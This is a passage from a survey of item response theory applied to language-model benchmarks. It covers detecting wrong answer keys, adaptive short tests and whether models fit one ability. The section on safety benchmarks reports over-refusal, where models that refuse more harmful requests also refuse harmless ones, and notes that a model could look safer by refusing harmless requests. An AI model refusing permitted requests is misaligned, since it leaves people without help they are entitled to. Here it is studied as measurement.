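Finally they return to all 19,164 items and fit a 4PL curve to each one twice, with the ceiling d forced to 1 and then to 0. The discrimination is positive in both fits. With d = 1, the curve rises from the floor c to 1. With d = 0, the 4PL formula becomes

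c / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))),

which falls from c to zero as ability increases. The test statistic is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve, averaged over the models. A positive value means that the falling curve fits better.

Suppose the weaker half of the models match an item's key and the stronger half do not. A steep falling curve predicts this almost perfectly, so its average log-likelihood is close to 0. The best-fitting rising curve is flat at 50%, which gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.69, is about the largest possible. If success on the item is unrelated to ability, both curves flatten and Δℓ is close to zero.

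Even a small positive Δℓ can be informative. If the models answer independently, a Δℓ of 0.05 means that the 114 models' answers are about 300 times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one (exp(0.05 × 114)). One item with a much higher Δℓ, 0.385, concerns a JavaScript function that should return two counts. The code marked as better in the answer key returns only the second count, because of a quirk of JavaScript's syntax, while the rejected code returns both.

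Fitting the 4PL once and looking for low ceilings is simpler but has two drawbacks. The fitted ceilings barely rank the items, since 12,357 of them were above 0.999, and the software sometimes returns a poor solution. One item with a wrong answer key got a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve described its answers better.

### How reliable are the flags?

Land and Bikel compared their test with other ways of ranking the same items by how suspicious they are. The table gives the share of wrong answer keys among the most suspicious items, leaving out items with no single best answer.

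| Signal | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling test | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten best models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with accuracy on the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% |
| Low fitted ceiling (4PL) | 95% | 87% |
| Low discrimination (2PL) | 95% | 72.5% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

The forced-ceiling test does only slightly better than counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key. A reviewer who checks 200 items finds 190 wrong keys with the test and 183 with the count. Over the 874 items to which the test gives a positive Δℓ, its precision is 81.0%, against 78.6% for the count, if items with no single best answer also count as faults. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the key. Land and Bikel acknowledge this, and point out that their test avoids an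 arbitrary choice of how many top models to count. The test needs a reasonably large set of models. With only seven, its precision in the top 100 dropped to 71%, below the 75% for simple disagreement.

All of these percentages depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which read arguments for the key from up to three strong models and arguments for the leading alternative from up to three, then classed the key as right, wrong or a matter of taste. This is partly circular, because the test is meant to find items on which strong models reject the key, and a strong model then judges whether they were right to reject it. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 respondents. Removing it from the fit left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.999), but that does not rule out a bias that strong models share.

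The number of flags overstates the number of separate mistakes. Of the 874 flags, 596 come from RM-Bench, one of the four benchmarks with candidate answers. Its makers wrote each answer in three styles and built several items from each pair of answers, so one bad label can produce several flags.

The test also misses many faults. GPT-5.4 found a fault in about 3% of the items without a flag, or roughly 550 items, compared with about 700 faulty items among the flagged ones. Some of the clearest errors are left out of the fit. Every general language model had rejected the key on 27 of the items that Land and Bikel dropped at the start. Land and Bikel inspected these 27 by hand and judged 22 keys wrong and the other five a matter of taste. Anyone who uses the method should therefore identify such items separately, which only requires counting how many models reject each key.

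Unusual response patterns can also point to unusual models. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect answer keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. This may be because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers tuned it too closely to them.

### Correlations instead of curves

Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions without fitting an IRT model. They start from the Rasch model, which researchers implicitly assume when they treat a model's mean score as its ability. Under the Rasch model, no two items can be negatively correlated across the models being evaluated. The last step of their proof requires only that the chance of answering each item correctly rises with ability, so that step would also hold for a 2PL model with positive discriminations.

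They compute three statistics for each item and treat low or negative values as suspicious:

- the item-total correlation, between the results on the item and the models' total scores;
- the average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, which estimates how strongly two continuous traits would correlate if each produced a right answer above some threshold;
- the scalability coefficient, which adds up the item's covariances with all other items and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

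They first tried the three statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which an earlier team had marked as invalid. All three found the invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement, but each missed some that the others caught.

They then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and had people check them. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native speaker checked the Thai exam, and a psychologist who specialises in maths assessment checked the maths questions. One of AIR-Bench's original authors checked the questions from that safety benchmark. For the more factual sets, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

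In the best case, 42 of the 50 questions had a real flaw, a precision of 84%. The reviewers counted ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading faults, where the scoring software rejects a correct answer. In one GSM8K problem about the price of popsicles, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Because grading faults were so common, the precision should be compared with what random selection would achieve. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading, so a reviewer who picked GSM8K questions at random would have a precision of about 30% under this definition. Using the statistics, the reviewer still found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier team had missed.

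Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model make a first pass over the same 100 questions, giving it each question, the answer key and some sample answers. 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were invalid. This could save reviewers a lot of work on grading faults, which are tedious to find because someone has to read the models' answers as well as the question.

### Why a sound question can look faulty

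A wrong answer key is only one possible reason for low or negative discrimination. The item may also need a second skill, or the strong models in the set may all fail it for the same reason.

Truong and colleagues show that the correlations stay positive even when the questions test more than one skill, provided that every skill helps on every question that uses it and models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. The correlations can turn negative when models that are better at one skill are worse at another, or when a skill that helps on most questions hurts on a few. In a set that mixes general and specialised models, a good question from the specialists' field could therefore be flagged.

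The second trait can be a tendency to give a particular answer rather than a skill. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 questions from BabiQA, a test of simple deductions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The questions formed three clusters, which differed in which animal was the correct answer. A model inclined to answer "wolf" does well on questions where that is correct, regardless of how well it reasons.

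In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of pattern in the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. In a task about following directions, questions with the answer "Yes" and questions with the answer "No" formed two separate groups. In another task, two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

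The pattern depends partly on how answers are scored. In a second experiment, with 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found a stronger pattern when they compared the probabilities a model gave to the option labels than when they compared the probabilities it gave to the options' full text. If the strong models in a set lean towards "No", a question whose correct answer is "Yes" could get a negative discrimination even though its answer key is right.

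Strong models can also choose the same wrong option. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, modelled which option each of 189 models preferred on 31,554 multiple-choice questions. In many recent benchmarks, they found that questions had, on average, more than one wrong option that was the most likely choice at some level of ability. If the best models available are at that level, they converge on the wrong option while weaker models guess, and the curve falls just as it would if the answer key were wrong. Better models may later get the question right, so the test is worth rerunning when they appear.

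Land and Bikel think this happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their test flagged six of its 165 questions. They treat all six as false alarms, because GPQA's makers kept a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly. But Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to judge the questions themselves, so some of the six answer keys may still be wrong.

RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer style to substance, is the hardest case for the method. Its hard version pairs a terse answer, which the key marks as better, with a detailed, well-formatted answer that contains a planted error. The forced-ceiling test flagged 32% of the hard chat items. If strong models tend to prefer long answers, these flags could reflect the bias that the benchmark is meant to expose, and GPT-5.4 may have the same preference.

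The response matrix cannot settle this, but reading the items helps. Land and Bikel found that the makers had often shortened the preferred answer until it was useless. In one item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The preferred answer only restates the task in one sentence, while the rejected one contains a working program, so the key is hard to defend whatever kind of answer the models tend to choose.

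### Auditing whole benchmarks

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used item parameters to judge entire benchmarks. It covered 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items and estimated 4PL parameters with PSN-IRT, a method based on two neural networks. It had only 12 respondents, including four chosen because they were weak.

Their best-supported finding is saturation. For each item, they calculated the slope of the curve at the ability of the strongest model. A slope near zero means that a somewhat better model would hardly score higher. Slopes were low in most of the benchmarks, especially GSM8K and ARC-C, a set of school science questions. An item that is far too hard also has a slope near zero, so one has to check accuracy too. The finding applies only to the models tested, the strongest of which were from the generation of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and later models will have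 made the saturation worse.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the benchmarks are not difficult enough. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3 had an ability well above 3.0. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that DeepSeek-V3 had at least an 88% chance of answering nearly every question correctly, assuming a discrimination of 1, a floor of zero and a ceiling of one. Yet many of the models had trouble with two of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA.

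When the best models fail an item, software fitting a 4PL model can either set the item's difficulty above their ability or lower its ceiling, which is the highest probability of a correct answer that any model can reach. Both options may fit these models' answers equally well. A low maximum difficulty may therefore partly reflect how the software divided the failures between the two parameters.

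Zhou and colleagues read low ceilings as a sign of flawed question design, and found many low ceilings in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA. Land and Bikel list two more possible causes, a wrong answer key and a question that is too hard for the models tested. On GPQA Diamond, excessive difficulty seems more likely, because with a larger and newer set of models, a rising curve fitted at least as well as a falling one on 159 of the 165 questions.

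The evidence is weakest for contaminated items, which are those a model has already seen in its training data. Zhou and colleagues found many items with an unusually high guessing parameter, meaning that even weak models often answer them correctly, and took this as a sign of contamination. But weak models also succeed on easy questions and on questions whose wording gives the answer away, and an item that every model has memorised looks the same as an easy one.

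Only four models in the set are weak, so the lower end of each curve also depends on very few answers. Fei and colleagues note that guessing parameters are usually hard to estimate from the data, and in the classifier experiments these parameters had no clear link to guessing. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with training data. Their introduction says that the benchmarks "exhibit data contamination in numerous items", but the parameters support only the milder claim in their analysis, that such items indicate a risk.

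### What human review adds

A reviewer can read the question, work out the answer and see why the models disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a small example from a study of statistics exams. The researchers checked every multiple-choice question that no model or only one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong keys. The others were hard, needed a picture, or referred to another question the models had not seen. The number of correct answers was much the same in all of these cases, so the counts alone did not show which keys were wrong.

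Reviewers can also trace an error to its source. One item in JudgeBench asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls along a curve. According to Land and Bikel, the original problem had the correct answer, 209.1 metres. When the question was expanded to ten options for a later benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the key changed to 198.7 metres. The same wrong key then carried over to JudgeBench. Knowing this, reviewers can correct the item and look for the same mistake in other benchmarks that use MMLU-Pro questions.

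Some faults take particular knowledge to spot. The Thai-speaking reviewer who worked with Truong and colleagues noticed that text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral 7 as 3, which removed the correct option from a question. In AIR-Bench, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores than models that understood it.

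Human review can also correct errors by the language model that supplies the labels. Land and Bikel read every item with Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged the answer key correct when both answers were acceptable. It also upheld the key for an item that required at least ten palindromes, apparently relying on other models' miscounts. The preferred answer had only seven valid palindromes, and the rejected one had eight.

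Item statistics are still useful after expert review. Experts reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions, and Jiang and colleagues found far fewer items with low or negative discrimination there than in MMLU, although the comparison is loose because different models answered the two benchmarks. Some MMLU-Pro items still discriminated poorly, and Jiang and colleagues recommend checking those again for ambiguity, wrong keys and irrelevant cues.

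## Does it make tests shorter without losing accuracy?

Testing one language model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes over 4,000 GPU hours or costs more than $10,000 in access fees, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Developers repeat such tests many times during training. Some items reveal much more about a model than others, so an evaluator could save money by using only the informative ones.

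A short test built this way has to beat the simplest alternative, picking questions at random and averaging the results. For a model with accuracy p on the full benchmark, the average over n random items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The mean absolute error is about 0.8 times that. At an accuracy of 70%, it is 5.2 percentage points with 50 items, 3.7 with 100 and 1.8 with 400. The size of the full benchmark hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Cutting MMLU from 14,000 questions to a random 100 therefore still gives a score within four points of the full result on average, without IRT.

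### An adaptive test, step by step

IRT offers two ways to shorten a test. In a fixed short test, every model answers the same selected items, which have to be informative over a wide range of ability. In an adaptive test, software picks each question based on the model's earlier answers, so stronger models soon get harder questions. Both need item parameters from an earlier calibration.

Suppose an adaptive test can draw on six items with these parameters.

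| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination a | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Difficulty b | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The new model hasn't answered any items yet, so the software starts at θ = 0, the average of the calibration set. It calculates the information a²P(1 − P) of each item at that ability. Item 1 has exactly the right difficulty, but its information is only 0.25. Item 2 is slightly too hard but much steeper, and its information is 0.92, so the software gives the model item 2.

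If the model answers correctly, its record so far is perfect, so the software needs the standard normal assumption about abilities to get a finite estimate. The most probable ability is then the θ that solves

Σ aⱼxⱼ − Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ) = θ,

where the sums cover the items asked so far. The solution here is 0.66. At that ability, item 3 is the most informative of the remaining items. Suppose the model gets it wrong and then gets the next one right.

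| Step | Item asked | Its information | Answer | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item 2 | 0.92 | right | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Item 3 | 0.89 | wrong | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Item 4 | 0.52 | right | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The standard error is 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 comes from the normal assumption. The test continues until the standard error falls below a chosen limit or the model has answered a set number of items.

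Li and colleagues' version of this procedure, ATLAS, starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to zero. It then picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that the same few questions do not appear in every test. It updates θ to the average of the plausible abilities instead of the most probable one. The test stops when the standard error reaches 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the setting, but always uses between 30 and 500 items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, always choose the single most informative item and usually stop after a fixed number of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies their selection rule to safety benchmarks.

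### From a few answers to a full score

Most people want to know what percentage of the whole benchmark a model would answer correctly. Its percentage on an adaptive test doesn't estimate this, because the model mostly gets questions it has about an even chance of solving.

Maia Polo and colleagues introduced the usual solution, which they call p-IRT. It keeps the answers the model gave and fills the gaps with probabilities from the item curves:

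estimated score = (right answers + sum of Pⱼ(θ) over the items not asked) / number of items in the benchmark.

In the example, the model got two of three questions right. At θ = 0.71, its chances of answering the three unasked items (1, 5 and 6) correctly are 0.67, 0.97 and 0.96. Adding these to its two correct answers gives an estimated score of 4.60 out of 6, or 77%, although it answered 67% of its questions correctly.

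This prediction depends on the curves being right. If they are biased, asking more questions barely helps until the answers cover much of the benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also offer gp-IRT, a weighted average of p-IRT and the ordinary score on the sampled items. The ordinary score gets the weight

λ = B² / (v/n + B²),

where B is the typical error of the IRT prediction and v is the variance of a single answer. With an error of three points and a variance of 0.2, the weight is 0.31 for 100 random items and 0.64 for 400.

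### The first short benchmarks

To build *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues described each item by its IRT parameters, grouped similar items into clusters, and kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster. They weighted each kept item in proportion to its cluster's size. Their IRT model represented each language model by several abilities instead of one.

They had results for 395 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest. With 100 items per benchmark, 600 out of about 29,000, the average error was about two points. On MMLU, the error exceeded four points for only one of 99 test models. The method also stayed accurate on 40 models that developers had specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance. Clustering items directly by which models had answered them correctly was much less accurate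 on those models.

By the formula for random sampling, a plain average needs about 330 questions to get within two points for a model with 70% accuracy. By this estimate, random sampling alone cuts MMLU from 14,000 questions to about 330, and *tinyBenchmarks* removes about 230 more.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues released metabench later in 2024. It selects items that are informative at different levels of ability. Its response matrix is much larger, with 5,055 models and 28,632 items according to Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, although many of those models are variants of one another. When Li and colleagues compared it with ATLAS, metabench's main selection did very well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where 154 items gave an error of 1.7 points. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most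 plausible continuation of a text, 93 items gave an error of 5.0 points, about twice that of 100 random items.

### What adaptive tests gain

To follow models during training, Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested 61 to 94 saved checkpoints from each of six other models. They measured how much a model's rank differed between related benchmarks, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU, and how much its training curve fluctuated between checkpoints. They did not aim to predict the full score.

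Their design separates the effect of the ability scale from that of adaptive selection. Lower numbers are better in both halves of the table.

| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
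| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Scoring the answers with IRT produced most of the improvement in rank distance, but little of that improvement remained at 500 items. Adaptive selection mattered more for smoothing the curves. It halved the fluctuation even at 500 items, where the ability scale alone did not reduce it. Compared with metabench, a fixed test with the same number of items, the adaptive test had almost the same rank distance (8.6 against 8.7) but less than a third of the fluctuation.

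Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty items, because a wrong answer key tends to lower an item's discrimination. Random tests of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive tests. No single test length suits every model. A test that stopped once its ability estimate was precise enough needed about 20 HellaSwag items at the beginning of one training run and over 80 midway.

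ATLAS was calibrated on far more models, over 3,000. Li and colleagues held back a tenth of them for testing and compared ATLAS's results with those from 100 randomly chosen items. The table shows results for the strictest setting, a standard error of 0.1.

| | Items, ATLAS | Error in θ, ATLAS | Error in θ, random | Error in score, ATLAS | Error in score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
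| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Li and colleagues report that ATLAS uses up to 90% fewer items than the full benchmark. Compared with 100 random items, it used 30 to 59 fewer and had about the same error in the score. The random baseline also relied on IRT, because Li and colleagues used p-IRT to convert the random answers into a score. This may have made the baseline worse on WinoGrande, where its error was 4.9 points. A plain average of 100 random answers has a typical error of at most four points, whatever the model's accuracy.

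The reported precision may also be overstated. With a standard error of 0.1, the typical error in θ should be about 0.08, but on HellaSwag it was twice that. The standard error formula treats the item parameters as exact and the answers as independent, so its result can be too small. Part of the gap may also come from Li and colleagues estimating ability differently on the short and full tests.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has the fairest comparison with random selection. Its data cover 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers calibrated on three quarters of the models, then predicted each remaining model's full score from its short-test result and estimated ability. They also drew 100 random sets of items at each test length and put them through the same prediction step, so any difference had to come from the choice of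 items.

With about ten items chosen adaptively, the error on three benchmarks was 18% to 34% lower than with ten chosen at random, and the rank correlation with the full results was 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and by 50 items random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Ten random items would give the same cost saving as the 97% to 99% reported for ten adaptive ones, so IRT's contribution is the lower error.

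Adaptive testing kept its advantage over random selection for longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. Random selection took about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones, and beyond 100 items the two methods were indistinguishable. The researchers also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of three groups of related benchmarks. The errors of the fixed tests and of random sets of the same size were 0.047 and 0.062 for the first group, 0.041 and 0.048 for the second, and 0.065 and 0.067 for the third.

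### Random questions, better predictions

The gain from IRT might come from choosing good questions or from making better use of the answers. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests this with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The strongest simple alternative picks questions at random, then uses a regression fitted to the calibration models to predict a model's full score from its answers to those questions.

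They also tried a more cautious method called AIPW. For each new model, it fits a regression that predicts the model's result on an item from the calibration models' results on the same item. It uses these predictions only to correct the plain average. Suppose a model gets 70% of the sampled items right, and the regression predicts 68% accuracy on those items but 64% on the rest of a large benchmark. The sample was evidently about four points too easy, so the estimate drops to 66%.

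In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues split the models at random into calibration and test sets. In the other, they calibrated on the weakest half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Random split, 50 items | Random split, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
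| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new models resembled the old ones, regression on random items beat both IRT methods at 50 items, so a good estimate at that length does not require careful item selection. At 200 items, p-IRT was slightly ahead.

gp-IRT had an error of 3.3 points with 50 items and 2.1 with 100. A plain average needed 100 and 200 random items to match those errors, so using IRT reduced error about as much as doubling the sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random sampling with twice as many items outperforms every other method. In their averages, however, regression had a lower error with 50 items (2.9 points) than a plain average had with 100 (3.3).

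### When the new model is better than all the old ones

The table's last two columns represent the case of a company testing its best new model. In those columns, regression was off by more than 11 points even with 200 items. A regression fitted only to weak models tends to predict scores in their range. IRT did not fail this badly, but it lost its advantage over the plain average. gp-IRT was about as accurate as the plain average at 50 items and half a point worse at 200.

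Hofmann and colleagues describe one reason for this. The software assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no calibration model solved. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these items but cannot distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly, as do Maia Polo and colleagues.

AIPW was the only method that still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The improvement was small, at 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. AIPW's correction compares two averages of predictions that, with random sampling, differ only by chance, so bad predictions make the correction useless but don't bias the estimate.

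Tests on newer models have given milder results. Maia Polo and colleagues still got errors of about two points when they calibrated on older models and tested on the most recent quarter. Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest setting, the error in the score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points, and the error in θ rose from 0.084 to 0.126. However, newer models are not always better. Public leaderboards contain many small or modified models, so a split by date, unlike Zhang and colleagues' split, can leave most of the test models within the range of the calibration set.

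### Choosing a better random sample

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines how random sampling of questions goes wrong. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a sample with too many easy questions raises all their scores together. Most samples give reasonable scores, but a few give very inaccurate ones for every model, and testing more models does not average out this error.

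Their method, BestRand, is designed to avoid the bad draws. To choose k items, it draws a random pool four times that size and has five cheap "probe" models answer every item in it. It then draws 128 candidate samples of k items from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The target models answer only that sample, and their score is a plain average. The probe models give as many answers as 20 runs of the short test would, so the method is worthwhile mainly when many models will take the test or old answers are available.

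On 44 text benchmarks, with samples of 2% to 50% of the items, the average error was 2.92 points for BestRand, 3.47 for ordinary random sampling and 3.65 for *tinyBenchmarks*. The three methods ranked in the same order on 16 multimodal benchmarks and 10 benchmarks for AI agents. When Ling and colleagues built the samples with weak models and tested strong ones, the error was 1.74 points for BestRand, 2.02 for random sampling and 2.46 for *tinyBenchmarks*.

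This is a hard test for IRT because every method had only five models to learn from, whereas *tinyBenchmarks* originally used about 300. Ling and colleagues found that methods that learn from past results improved with more models, and with hundreds or thousands, the best were about as accurate as BestRand. But five may be realistic for a new benchmark that few models have been tested on.

### Why the studies disagree

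Much of the disagreement arises because the short tests are meant to recover different scores. Li and colleagues mainly compare θ on the short test with θ on all the items. These two estimates are likely to agree because the full estimate gives most weight to the steepest items, which an adaptive test also selects. The percentage score weights every item equally, and ATLAS predicted it little or no better than 100 random items did, though it used fewer items.

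An unrepresentative sample of questions usually distorts scores more than rankings. If all models answer the same random sample and it is too easy, their scores rise together and their order changes little. Ling and colleagues report that the leading methods all preserve rankings well, so they judge the methods mainly by score error. Hofmann and colleagues instead test whether a model's rank carries over to another benchmark. Their large gain over accuracy on a random sample is therefore compatible with the small gains in studies of score prediction.

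The measured advantage also depends on the baseline. A plain average of answers to randomly chosen questions is easier to beat than those same answers scored with IRT or put through the short test's prediction step. The safety study used the stricter kind of baseline and found that adaptive selection helped most on very short tests.

Another problem with score prediction, Krumdick and colleagues point out, is that the full score includes the short test's items, so the error has to reach zero once the test covers the whole benchmark. They avoided this by predicting scores on tasks from which the model had answered no items. Their data contain the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 rounds, they calibrated an IRT model with several abilities on 55 models and tested the other ten. After 16 adaptively chosen items, the IRT model predicted their scores on 112 unseen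 tasks with an average error below seven points. Some of that error is unavoidable because each task was scored on 128 items. Even a prediction equal to a model's true accuracy would typically miss by up to 3.5 points.

They also counted tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because the number of items is a poor measure of cost. With GPT-4o, one item from a set of puzzles about damaged tables cost 60 times as much as a typical MMLU question on world religions. When the software chose items by their information divided by their expected cost, the number of tokens needed to reach a seven-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply choosing the cheapest items did not work well.

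## Which assumptions come from human testing, and do models meet them?

Using a short test to predict answers that a model never gave works only if the item curves describe language models as well as they describe people. Examiners who use the curves assume unidimensionality, local independence, that each curve has the right shape, and that an item's curve is the same for everyone.

### One ability or several?

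The assumption of unidimensionality lets an analyst place every model on a single line and predict its result on any item from its position. One way to test it is to estimate each model's ability on several benchmarks separately, then work out how many underlying factors would reproduce the correlations between them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does this for 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One factor explains 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%.

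The researchers call the first factor refusal strictness. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests, and abilities on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.89. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlates with ability on the other two at −0.67 to −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while the third, contextual harm, correlates with it at 0.65.

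The evidence against a single ability is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. On a common index of fit, where the conventional minimum is 0.95, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. When the researchers also fitted several abilities directly to 5,055 individual items, the BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, was best with two abilities. A third ability still improved predictions for held-out models, but by less than half as much as the second.

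A single ability fitted to all the items mostly measured strictness. Success on HarmBench rose with this ability and success on OR-Bench-Hard fell, so a model could appear safer by refusing harmless requests. An analyst who deleted items with negative discrimination as faulty would remove many of the items that penalise such refusals.

A mixture of opposed abilities is also hard to measure with a short test. For the plain average of the three refusal benchmarks, 25 adaptively chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.79 with the full result. The correlation was 0.96 after the researchers reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing counted as success. The reversed average measures strictness coherently, but a model that refused everything would rank first.

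*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for separate abilities across a wider range of tests. It uses multidimensional IRT, which gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about the purpose of each benchmark. The results showed two dominant abilities, which Ai2 labels general reasoning and safety.

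Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose. MMLU-Pro scores correlated with general reasoning at 0.97, and scores on the jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers, correlated with safety at about 0.9 in absolute value. But BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated with reasoning at 0.85 and with safety at −0.06. In one BBQ question, about a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who is who before its answer can show any prejudice about age.

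Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities, and over-refusal may be an example. BenchMIRT grouped the harmless prompts in one jailbreak benchmark with general reasoning. The safety study had no general reasoning benchmarks, and there over-refusal was the opposite end of the strictness scale.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. This does not show that the second ability helped, because the simpler method doesn't account for differences in difficulty, which IRT with a single ability would also capture. The plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on held-out questions.

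Suppose a test measures two skills, using maths and reading questions that all have difficulty 0. Model M has maths ability 2 and reading ability 0, so it solves 88% of the maths questions and 50% of the reading questions. Model R has the opposite abilities. If an analyst fits a single Rasch ability θ for each model, the result depends on the mix of maths and reading questions.

| Test | θ of model M | θ of model R |
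|---|---|---|
| 80 maths, 20 reading | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| 50 maths, 50 reading | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 maths, 80 reading | 0.31 | 1.42 |

Here θ mixes the two skills in proportions set by whoever assembled the test. It also predicts performance on each skill poorly. On the first test, M's θ of 1.42 implies that it solves about 80% of the reading questions, but it solves half. The 2PL can weight the majority skill even more heavily, because the questions that test it correlate with one another and so get higher discriminations. If models that are good at maths are equally good at reading, though, every mix ranks the models in the same order and a single θ does little harm.

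Scores on capability benchmarks come closer to this favourable case. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. They treat a whole benchmark as one item and a model's percentage score as its response:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. WinoGrande has a fixed difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 therefore implies a score of 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5's 2.65 implies 93%.

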